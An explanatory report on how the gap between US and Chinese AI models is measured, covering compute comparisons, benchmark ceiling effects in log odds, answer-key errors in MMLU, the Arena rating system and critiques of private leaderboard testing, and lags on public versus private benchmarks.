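Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues for measuring the US lead in computing power rather than months. He puts the American advantage at about nine to one and considers it more important than a few months' lead in research. If the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies, whether to do work or to defend against attacks. The advantage in research speed is smaller, because researchers can't simply divide the work among more machines. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research only 1.9 times as fast. He concludes that the US lead is large enough for the country to slow down, provided it also protects its models. Otherwise, China might gain the same capabilities by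 stealing or distilling one.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) used a similar argument to explain why Chinese models did so well despite export controls. The controls can affect a whole industry more easily than one training run. A country can therefore have one excellent model and still lack the chips to serve it to everyone who wants it, and comparing countries' best models won't reveal the shortage.

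National totals of computing power can also mislead. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that a five-to-one American advantage would produce a lead of only three to six months because no company has more than a fraction of its country's chips. It estimates Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5% to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. In its scenario, China has 15% of the world total and puts two-thirds of that into one national project, which would then have at least as much computing power as OpenAI even if the US kept its large national advantage.

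For a business, the cost of finished work may matter more than ability or chips. Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, argues that the title's question may be beside the point, because China is competing with models cheap enough and good enough for mass use. But Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, thinks the price of a token is the wrong way to judge cheapness. Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so K3 would cost more if it needed more than twice as many tokens for the same answer. Thompson had heard that it used significantly more tokens, enough to cancel the saving.

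By December, the Chinese model was both worse and more expensive in some comparisons. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index at an average cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. Huxiu concluded that China had almost lost its price advantage, but one expensive model is too little evidence for that. The demanding tasks in the index may also differ from the routine work that customers give to cheap Chinese models.

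An average over many subjects is also a poor guide to danger. Someone defending a hospital's network needs to know whether freely available models can break into it, and it's little comfort that better American models exist. The House committee that attributed much Chinese progress to extraction also warned that the risks were rising as the models improved. The overall lag isn't a reliable guide to the lag in hacking, since it overstated that lag for GLM-5.2 and understated it for Kimi K3. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire used the joint British and American test of K3 to answer Moonshot's claim that K3 was comparable to the best American models, though the test covered only hacking.

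### The points in dispute

Someone could believe that Chinese models are good enough for most work, that they are seven months behind, and that neither fact settles whether the United States can slow down. The real disagreements are narrower, and evidence could answer each of these questions:

1. When scores converge on a benchmark, are the models becoming more alike, or has the benchmark run out of questions that separate them?
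2. Does a small gap in Arena ratings mean a small gap in ability, or do voters often fail to notice which model is more capable?
3. Do Chinese models lose more ground than American ones when testers replace public questions with private ones?
4. How much does the lag change with the choice of index, of the American model to match, and of the date to count from?
5. How much of a Chinese model's score comes from distilling American models, and does the ability carry over to unfamiliar work?
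6. Is the lag growing? Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, so at the average lag of seven months a Chinese model would match it in June 2027.
7. Would Chinese progress slow down if American progress did, or if Chinese companies lost access to American models and chips?
8. What does it cost to complete the same task to the same standard with each country's models?
9. Is the lag in hacking, or in another dangerous skill, longer or shorter than the average?

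## Why scores converge on benchmarks that models have nearly solved

Scores bunch together near a test's maximum even when abilities differ widely, which statisticians call a *ceiling effect*. The effect follows from simple arithmetic, which also shows how much of a shrinking gap it can explain.

### The logistic curve

CAISI's scale rests on a formula from exam design. Every model has an ability, every question has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

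chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. As ability rises, that chance follows an S-shaped *logistic curve*, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Near the top, a large gain in ability adds very few points to the score.

The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance is odds of 1, a 90% chance is odds of 9, and a 99% chance is odds of 99. A given lead in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every question, easy or hard. The logarithm of the odds, called the *log odds*, equals ability minus difficulty and, unlike a percentage, has no maximum.

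CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. On this kind of scale, borrowed from chess, 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so a lead of 460 points multiplies them by about 14. The formula then gives these scores on questions of different difficulty:

| Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.3 |
| 1% | 12.5% | 11.5 |
| 21% | 79% | 58 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
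| 90% | 99.2% | 9 |
| 97% | 99.8% | 3 |

The lead in ability is the same in every row. The rows can also represent one benchmark over time. If both models improve at the same speed, the gap between their scores first widens to 58 points and then shrinks to almost nothing, so anyone who started measuring halfway through would see only the shrinking.

### Real tests are messier

CAISI's results for the two models partly fit this pattern. The last column of the next table shows GPT-5.5's odds of success divided by DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

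| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 78% | 44% | 34 | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 33 | 4.4 |
| SMT 2025 (competition maths) | 99% | 96% | 3 | 4.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% | 6 | 2.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 81% | 74% | 7 | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience (expert science) | 79% | 74% | 5 | 1.3 |

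The three-point gap in competition maths is about as large, in odds, as the 33-point gap on abstract puzzles, but this estimate is uncertain. CAISI rounds scores to whole percentages, so the odds ratio for SMT 2025 could be anything from 2.4 to 9.4. On another maths contest, PUMaC 2024, both models scored 96%.

None of the ratios is near 14. One reason is that the formula applies to single questions, while a benchmark mixes easy and hard ones. Suppose the stronger model's odds of answering correctly are 14 times the weaker model's on every question, and the weaker model has a 50% chance on half the questions and a 1% chance on the rest. The weaker model then scores 25.5% overall and the stronger model 53%, an odds ratio of only 3.3. Converting a whole benchmark's score into odds therefore tends to understate a lead.

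The ceiling can't explain the close scores in the bottom two rows. Both models had about 20 points or more left to gain on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience, yet they scored within seven points of each other. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek V4 Pro is closer to GPT-5.5 in those subjects. That is also the simplest explanation for the LiveBench scores behind Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% figure. Those scores, 83.4 and 81.1, give an odds ratio of about 1.2, so the gap stays small after conversion unless LiveBench's true maximum is well below 100.

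### Stanford's four benchmarks

The best-known evidence for convergence in 2024 came from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, which gave the American lead over Chinese models on four benchmarks at the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. The four were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects), MMMU (expert-level questions that combine text and images), MATH (competition math problems) and HumanEval (164 short programming exercises).

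Stanford HAI printed the gaps but only plotted the Chinese scores, so those scores have to be calculated by subtracting each gap from the American score. For MMLU, the chapter gives 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, which implies 68.9% for the best Chinese model. For MMMU, it gives American scores of 59.4% and 78.2%, which imply Chinese scores of 45.9% and 70.1%. It doesn't give the 2023 American scores on MATH and HumanEval, but the minimum odds ratio can still be calculated from the gap, because the odds ratio for a given gap is smallest when one score is as far above 50% as the other is below it.

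| Benchmark | Gap, end of 2023 | Gap, end of 2024 | Odds ratio, end of 2023 | Odds ratio, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 17.5 points | 0.3 points | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| MMMU | 13.5 points | 8.1 points | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| MATH | 24.3 points | 1.6 points | at least 2.7 | 1.2 |
| HumanEval | 31.6 points | 3.7 points | at least 3.7 | undefined |

If the scores are taken at face value, most of the convergence remains on two of the four benchmarks when the gap is measured in log odds. On MMLU the gap shrank by 98% in points and by 96% in log odds. On MATH it shrank by 93% in points and by at least 84% in log odds. A ceiling effect alone would not shrink the log-odds gap this much, because two models 0.3 points apart at around 90% have nearly equal odds as well as nearly equal scores.

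On MMMU, where neither country's model was close to the maximum score, the gap shrank by 40% in points but only 22% in log odds. The gap on HumanEval can't be converted to log odds, because a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a special prompting method solved all 164 problems, and a perfect score has infinite odds. If that was the American entry, the Chinese one missed six problems. If the American system had missed one, the ratio of its odds to the Chinese system's would have been about six.

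### Which American model was in the comparison

The near-ties on MMLU and MATH are doubtful for a bigger reason than the ceiling, because the reported MMLU gaps are hard to reconcile with other scores in the same Stanford chapter. It lists o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first model to reason at length before answering, at 92.3%, and o1, released that December, at 90.8%. A gap of 0.3 points from o1-preview would put a Chinese model at 92.0%, above o1. Stanford HAI also put the MMLU gap between closed and open-weight models at 0.1 points, which would put an open-weight model at 92.2%. It credited Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 with closing that gap, but it is hard to believe that either beat o1 by more than a point.

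The comparison more likely left out the o1 models and used a model like GPT-4o, which scored 88.0%. The MATH figures also suggest this. Stanford HAI put the best system of 2024 0.3 points below the human baseline of 90%, or at about 89.7%, although its own chart shows o1 at 94.8%. The comparison did use o1 on MMMU, where the gap between US and Chinese models was still 8.1 points.

Putting the o1 models back changes the result:

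| Benchmark | US score | Chinese score (inferred) | Gap | Odds ratio, end of 2023 | Odds ratio, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 92.3% | 87.7% | 4.6 points | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| MATH | 94.8% | 88.1% | 6.7 points | at least 2.7 | 2.5 |

The gap on MMLU now shrinks by about half in log odds. The gap on MATH may hardly have shrunk, though it could have shrunk a good deal if the 2023 ratio was well above the minimum. These figures depend on inferred scores. If the American score for MMLU in 2023 was 90% instead of 86.4%, the first ratio would be 3.4. Leaving out o1 changed the MMLU gap by only about four points, but with scores so near the ceiling, that was enough to turn a visible lead into a tie.

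In Epoch AI's own tests of open and closed models from the same period, o1 scored 20 points higher than the best downloadable model, Microsoft's Phi-4, on GPQA Diamond and 29 points higher on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH. Phi-4 is American, so these results don't measure the gap with China, but they do show that models 0.1 points apart on MMLU could be much further apart on harder tests. In a separate comparison by country, Epoch AI found the best American models consistently ahead of the best foreign ones on both GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5.

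A gap of 0.3 points is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Stanford HAI used the scores companies reported, and noted that on MMLU these could differ by as much as five points from academic researchers' results.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Benchmarks contain mistakes, so a model usually can't score 100% without having seen the answer key. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions were faulty. In virology, 57% of the questions checked had an error. Some faulty questions had the wrong answer in the key, some had several correct answers or none, and some were unclear or referred to missing material. One econometrics question, for example, refers to "equation 16" without including it.

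If the answer key marked every good answer to a faulty question as wrong, a perfect model would score about 93.5% on MMLU. In that case o1-preview, at 92.3%, had 1.2 points left to gain, while a Chinese model at 87.7% had 5.8. On the valid questions alone, the American model's odds of answering correctly would have been five times the Chinese model's at the end of 2024, up from 4.3 times at the end of 2023. The gap would therefore have grown slightly in 2024, the year it is said to have disappeared.

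That is an extreme case. A model can agree with a faulty key by luck, because the question was badly worded but still answerable, or because it memorised the key in training. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, some models did as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better, and they suggested memorisation as a possible reason. The real maximum therefore lies between 93.5% and 100%. Depending on where it lies, the gap on MMLU in 2024 either roughly halved or slightly widened, and MMLU scores alone aren't enough to determine which happened.

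Errors in the questions can also change how models rank. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B ranked first of ten leading models in college chemistry on the full set of questions, but eighth on the valid ones alone. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to joint first. Some of this movement is chance, because each subject has at most 100 questions. Some must also have a cause other than faulty questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score in human sexuality rose from 37% to 94%, and removing faulty questions could raise it that much only if most of the subject's questions were faulty.

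In its 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reported invalid-question rates of up to 42%, with the highest for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. These rates probably show how well a method finds faulty questions, not how many a benchmark contains. The chart labels the measure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turn out to be faulty. The best score on GSM8K was also already 97.7% in 2024, which would be very hard to reach if 42% of the answers were unusable.

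### How many benchmarks have reached the ceiling

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counted a benchmark as saturated when the top five models' scores were too close to tell apart statistically. It used the best score so far as a stand-in for the benchmark's true maximum, which nobody knows. Of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 were saturated, and older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated.

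The result depends on how much of a gap is attributed to chance. By the usual formula, a gap of more than about 2.3 points below a perfect score on HumanEval counts as real, so the 3.7 points in Stanford's table would qualify. Akhtar and colleagues used a stricter rule to keep very large benchmarks from dominating, treating each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. HumanEval then has 13 questions instead of 164, and a gap below a perfect score must exceed about 23 points to count as real. When they used the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, though the order from least to most saturated hardly changed. The "nearly half" figure is therefore imprecise, but the ranking is more reliable.

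Models with similar scores on a saturated benchmark can still differ in the quality of their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) looked only at questions that models had answered correctly and compared their solutions in pairs. The comparisons still helped show which models were more capable. The method's advantage shrank when the paper required more of the strongest models to have solved each question, partly because this excluded questions on which strong and weak solutions are easiest to tell apart. The method could make old benchmarks more informative for comparing US and Chinese models, but it relies on judgements of quality instead of an answer key.

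### The same effect at the bottom

A very hard test can also hide one model's lead over another, because the logistic curve is as flat at the bottom as at the top. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, GPT-4o and o1-preview each solved 1% of them. On AIME 2024, an easier but still demanding contest, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and o1-preview 44.6%, so o1-preview's odds of success were nearly eight times as high.

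Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor, because a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. GPQA Diamond offers four choices per question, so guessing gives about 25%. In Epoch AI's tests, Meta's Llama 2-70B scored 25%, DeepSeek's first large model, DeepSeek LLM 67B, scored 21%, and GPT-4 scored 33%. The 12-point gap between GPT-4 and DeepSeek's model doesn't measure how far behind DeepSeek was, because a much worse model would have scored about the same as DeepSeek's.

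Akhtar and colleagues call it *stagnation* when the leading models are indistinguishable but still far from the maximum. Unlike a saturated benchmark, a stagnant one can become useful again. OpenAI's o3 scored 25.2% on FrontierMath soon after every other model tested had scored 2% or less. In a comparison between countries, such a jump would turn a tie into a wide lead for the country that made it first.

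### What the ceiling can't prove

Saturation hides a lead whichever country's model has it. If DeepSeek V4 Pro were better at maths than GPT-5.5, a test on which both score 96% would not show it. The ceiling effect makes a tie weak evidence for parity, but showing that the United States is ahead still requires a test on which the best models score well below the maximum.

Harder benchmarks don't always show an American lead. MMLU-Pro is a tougher version of MMLU with more answer choices and fewer faulty questions. In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest MMLU-Pro score in Stanford HAI's chart, at 84.0%, ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini at 80.3%. The chart did not include the full o1, so it doesn't prove a Chinese lead either.

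Log odds also have limits as a measure of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody has found a scale on which equal distances mean equal differences in AI capability. Log odds are one reasonable choice because they remove the ceiling, but they treat a rise from 50% to 91% as about equal to a rise from 91% to 99%. The first rise may matter far more to someone drafting emails, while the second may matter more to someone who wants to leave software running unattended.

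A single ability score is also a simplification. Between GPT-4o and o1, the odds of success rose 1.3-fold on MMLU, 3.3-fold on GPQA Diamond, 12-fold on MATH and 28-fold on AIME 2024. If the ceiling alone compressed the MMLU scores, converting them into odds should have brought these four figures closer together. Faulty questions explain part of the difference. Most of it probably arises because OpenAI trained o1 to work through problems in steps, which helps a great deal with competition maths and much less with recalling facts.

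New benchmarks can exaggerate a lead by rewarding whoever trained for that kind of task first. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured*, the release of o1-preview widened the American lead on SuperCLUE, a Chinese set of tests, to 8.19%. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later. The lead was real while it lasted, but part of it came from a head start in one method that Chinese developers learned quickly. New benchmarks can also understate an American lead. If test makers keep only the questions that the best existing models get wrong, and most of those models are American, then American models start at a disadvantage.

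## What the Arena rating gap measures

The gap between two models' Arena ratings measures how often people prefer one model's answers to the other's. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview were only 39 points apart. Arena ratings have no maximum, so a score ceiling, which narrows gaps on MMLU, can't explain the small difference. But two models can have similar ratings and still differ a good deal in what they can do.

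### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two models the site picks, and can continue the conversation before voting. The visitor can choose a winner, call a tie or vote that "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By spring 2025, Arena had collected more than three million votes.

Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that met strong opponents. Arena instead uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a strength and finds the strengths that best fit all the results. Two models don't have to meet, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. The chance that a voter prefers one model to another depends only on d, the difference between their ratings:

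win chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The same logistic curve converts a rating gap into a chance of winning, with a rival model in place of an exam question. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance, a 100-point lead gives the higher-rated model 64%, and a 400-point lead gives it 91%. The American lead of 39 points gives Anthropic's model a 55.6% chance of beating ByteDance's.

The formula does not account for ties, which usually count as half a win for each side. If a third of the votes were ties of either kind, the American model would win 39 votes in 100, lose 28 and tie 33.

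Ratings also have a margin of error. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), the best-known critique of Arena, puts the standard error of a rating at about six points after 3,000 votes. The difference between two models with that many votes is then uncertain by about 18 points either way. By that standard, the 39-point gap reflects a real preference, but the five-point gap between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025 could have been chance.

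### Where the 2.7% comes from

Stanford HAI got 2.7% by dividing the 39-point gap by ByteDance's rating of 1,464. That percentage depends on where Arena's scale starts, which is arbitrary. According to the formula that Singh and colleagues give, Arena converts each model's strength into chess-style points and then adds 1,000. Without the added 1,000, the ratings are 503 and 464, and the same gap is 8.4%. Subtracting another 400 raises it to 61%. Neither change affects how often voters would be expected to prefer the American model, which is 55.6% of the time.

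Percentage gaps in Arena ratings are also easy to confuse with gaps in test scores. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the United States leads in model performance "by less than three percentage points", right after putting the 2023 gap at 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points. The 2023 figures came from fixed tests like MMLU, where a percentage point means one more right answer in every hundred. The newer figure is a percentage of an Arena rating, which isn't a share of anything, so the two sets of figures can't form a trend.

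The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index had already used percentages this way, putting the American lead at 9.26% in January 2024 and 1.70% in February 2025. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance* gives the same gaps as 103 and 23 points.

| Date | Gap in points | Stanford HAI's percentage | After subtracting 1,000 | Chance that voters prefer the US model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
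| January 2024 | 103 | 9.26% | about 90% | 64% |
| February 2025 (2025 edition) | 23 | 1.70% | 6.4% | 53% |
| February 2025 (2026 edition) | 5 | 0.4% | about 1% | 51% |
| March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 8.4% | 56% |

The American lead shrank during 2024 in every column, so the percentages show the right direction. But they are a poor guide to the size of the lead, and the same lead in points becomes a smaller percentage as ratings rise. A 103-point lead over a model rated 1,464 would be only 7.0%, although voters would prefer the leading model as strongly as they did in January 2024.

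The two rows for February 2025 are harder to reconcile. In the 2025 edition, Google's best model had 1,385 points, OpenAI's 1,366 and DeepSeek's 1,362. The 2026 edition uses a later export of the ratings, adjusted for the style of the answers, and puts OpenAI's o1 first with 1,405 points and DeepSeek-R1 at 1,400. DeepSeek is about as close to OpenAI in both editions, but Google leads only in the first. Whether a Chinese model "briefly matched" the best American one that month therefore depends on which version of the ratings is used, though the style adjustment may not be the only difference between them.

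Stanford HAI also reported two findings from one pair of ratings. Its highlights for policymakers gave 1.70% as the gap between closed and open-weight models. This is the same 23-point difference as the gap between US and Chinese models, because DeepSeek's model was both the highest-rated Chinese model and the highest-rated open-weight one.

### Why the best models bunch together

According to Stanford HAI, the top 15 models on Arena's text ranking were within about 46 points of each other in early 2026. With that gap, the first would beat the fifteenth only 57% of the time. Dola-Seed was the only Chinese model among them. Some of the closeness may reflect similar ability, but voting would produce close ratings even between quite unequal models.

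One reason is that many prompts are too easy to separate good models. Suppose that on four prompts in five both models answer well and voters split evenly, while on the fifth the stronger model gives the better answer 80% of the time. If voters always recognise the better answer, the stronger model wins 56% of all votes, which gives it a rating lead of 42 points. On the hard prompts alone, its lead would be 241 points. The American lead in March 2026 could have come from a large difference on hard prompts or a slight difference on all prompts, and the overall rating doesn't show which.

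Voters don't always recognise the better answer, either. If they pick the wrong one 30% of the time on the hard prompts, the stronger model's overall lead falls from 42 points to 17. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The problem could be worse on Arena, since people may ask a question because they don't know the answer.

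The prompts are also unrepresentative of the work people give to AI. Arena limits them to 12,000 characters, which rules out a long contract or a large program. A released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users with typical questions, not how well it performs in long tasks with real consequences. This is slightly overstated, because a voter who asks for a short program can run it to check that it works. But the conclusion fits the results for Kimi K3, which tied GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's text ranking although it got much less far than the strongest American models in a simulated network attack.

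An Arena rating doesn't show whether either answer was good. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month, and individual voters became harsher over time. But among voters who chose a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

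Voters' rising standards didn't change which model they liked better, which is reassuring for comparisons between countries. The higher standards may have pulled the ratings together slightly. In 14 pairs of models that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, "both are bad" rose from 15.5% of votes to 23.3%. If those votes count as half a win for each model, the lead of a model that wins 60% of the remaining votes would fall from 59 points to 54. First place is more fragile than a gap of this kind. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that dropping a handful of votes can change which model ranks first.

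### Length, formatting and hard prompts

In August 2024 GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LMSYS, the research group then running the site, suspected that presentation was part of the reason. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced *style control*, which adds four features to the Bradley–Terry calculation: the differences between the two answers in length and in number of headings, bold phrases and lists. The calculation estimates how much each feature affects votes and removes that effect from the models' ratings.

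Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, eight times that of the next feature, lists. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual in this kind of calculation, an answer one standard deviation longer gains as many votes as 43 extra rating points would bring. That is more than the gap between the US and China in March 2026, although Stanford HAI took that gap from ratings that already controlled for style.

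The site also has a category for hard prompts. Style control changed the rankings there as well as overall:

| Model | Overall | Overall, style control | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th | 4th | 2nd | 1st |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6th | 6th | 4th | 3rd |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th | 10th | 14th | 7th |
| GPT-4o mini | 6th | 11th | 4th | 11th |
| Grok-2 mini | 6th | 18th | 5th | 13th |
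| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | not listed | not listed | 16th | 14th |

Harder questions alone didn't lower the small models' rankings. GPT-4o mini ranked higher on hard prompts than overall, and fell to 11th only with style control. Voters seem to have kept rewarding long, neatly formatted answers when the questions got harder.

These tables include only one Chinese model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which rose two places, so they provide little evidence about China. Judging by the two versions of the February 2025 ratings, style control may have helped DeepSeek against Google but not against OpenAI, so it doesn't clearly favour either country.

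Style control can also remove real differences in quality. A step-by-step maths solution is longer and more likely to be right, and the calculation can't fully separate the effects of length and correctness. LMSYS acknowledged this and planned randomised trials. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, after newer models became noticeably more expressive.

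### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Developers can find out what voters like before releasing a model. Singh and colleagues examined data on two million match-ups and 243 models from 42 developers. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, a Canadian company with its own models on Arena. From January to March 2025, they also collected 5,864 match-ups and asked each model who had made it, in order to find unreleased models.

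Meta tested 27 unreleased model versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it launched Llama 4, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. A developer could release the version that scored best without ever disclosing the others' scores.

Publishing only the best of many scores raises the result even when all the versions are identical, because some get lucky votes. For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, the formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a lift of about 18 points. The formula is an approximation that overestimates the lift, and the exact average is about 14. Arena's estimate was around 11, so Arena and the paper differ little on how much luck adds.

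Arena and Singh and colleagues disagree mainly about versions whose true ratings differ. Suppose the true ratings of the 50 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points. The winner would then score about 47 points above a typical version. Only four of those points would be luck, and the other 43 would reflect voters' preference for that version. Singh and colleagues treat all 47 points as bias, because a developer limited to one attempt can't get them. Arena thinks it is good to help developers find their best model.

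In a test on the live site, the critics also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere image model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. That 38-point difference is almost as large as the American lead in March 2026, though each score had a margin of error of at least 20 points.

Arena also gives developers useful data, because their models receive visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The founders' paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), described a method for choosing which models to compare that would collect more votes on pairs whose results were still uncertain. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that the site was using it.

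To test the effect of training on Arena data, researchers trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, the win rate against the same opponent rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. The Arena data had taught the model to give answers that do well on Arena-style prompts without improving its general knowledge.

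### Arena's reply

Arena replied that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, that these rules had been public since March 2024, and that large companies test more models because they make more. It said it had tested nine models for Cohere in the first months of 2025, and that it shows the best models more often to give visitors better answers. It also argued that the advantage from selecting a version that scored well by luck fades as new votes come in, and that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. Finally, it said the training experiment didn't show a gain in human votes, because the experiment used ArenaHard, which has a language model as its judge.

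Arena objected to its critics' figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead, but the two sides differed mostly over what counts as open. The lower figure excludes models whose weights are public but whose training data or code isn't. With those models included, the critics' own estimates add up to 38.6%.

Arena is right that ArenaHard differs from the Arena leaderboard, and its estimate of the effect of luck holds up. It said less about hidden scores. Its first response stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison found this disappointing, because a company that can test dozens of versions and quietly withdraw those it doesn't release has a strong incentive to game the ranking.

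Arena later promised to mark retired models and to say explicitly that developers may test several versions. If a developer tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would label the released model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes would correct for a lucky early score, but the other versions' scores would stay secret, although Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish them all.

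### Which country's companies benefited

American companies did nearly all the private testing that the critics could identify in early 2025, and two of those companies had the most exposure to voters.

| Developer | Unreleased models found | Highest share of one day's match-ups for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (US) | 43 | 18% |
| Google (US) | 10 | 34% |
| Amazon (US) | 7 | 16% |
| OpenAI (US) | 3 | 34% |
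| Anthropic (US) | 0 | 16% |
| Alibaba (China) | 1 | 15% |
| StepFun (China) | 1 | 6% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0 | 13% |

The critics couldn't trace another 14 models, some of which may have been Chinese. Closed models also stayed on the site slightly more often than open-weight ones, which would have hurt Chinese developers more because most of their leading models are open.

The gap between the countries depends only on the best model from each, so Meta's 43 versions did not affect it. Google's ten might have, since Google held first place in the ratings Stanford HAI published for February 2025. None of the unreleased models identified a year earlier were from Anthropic, which led in March 2026, but the study does not cover what any company did later.

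If the private testing described in *The Leaderboard Illusion* raised the best American rating, the gap would have been smaller without it. In that case, the paper supports the claim that Chinese models have nearly caught up. Easy prompts and mistaken voters are better reasons to doubt that claim, because they make any American lead look smaller.

Support from Chinese-speaking users doesn't explain the convergence either. The share of prompts in Chinese fell from 16.4% in March 2024 to 6.2% in January 2025, while the American lead was shrinking.

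### The case for trusting the votes

People's preferences in open use matter in their own right. A company choosing an assistant to answer its staff's everyday questions wants to know which answers people like, and if the split is 56 to 44, the cheaper model may be good enough. Voters aren't told which model wrote each answer, so a famous name or a model's nationality can't sway them unless the answer reveals it.

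Arena is also harder to cheat than a fixed test, because it has no answer key to memorise and visitors keep writing new prompts. In the sample that Cohere received, about a fifth of the prompts duplicated others from the same month, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Most were still new, so a developer can't do well by storing answers and has to learn what voters like. That also improves the product for customers whose questions and tastes resemble the voters'.

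## Public tests compared with private ones

Unlike Arena's prompts, the questions in most benchmarks are fixed and free to download, so developers can train on them. Developers can also choose which results to publish. If Chinese developers gained more from these practices than American ones, their models would look closer to the frontier than they are, and the gap would be wider on questions that no developer had seen.

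Chinese models often fall further behind US models on private tests than on public ones. But private tests also tend to be harder and newer and to cover different subjects, so keeping the questions secret may explain only part of the difference.

### Seventeen benchmarks

*How far behind are open models?*, a study on the forum LessWrong, compared open-weight and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. The team set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months on each. The team collected about 110 such measurements.

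The most recent estimates, from around spring 2026, put open models 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones. Counting only Chinese open models gave much the same results back to July 2024. A score ceiling doesn't explain the difference, because the lag is measured in months rather than points. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest when DeepSeek-R1 came out and has grown since.

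The team suspects that developers of open models either left benchmark questions in their training data or trained with the tests in mind. It also thinks the lag in real work is probably longer than even the private tests show, because developers train their models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

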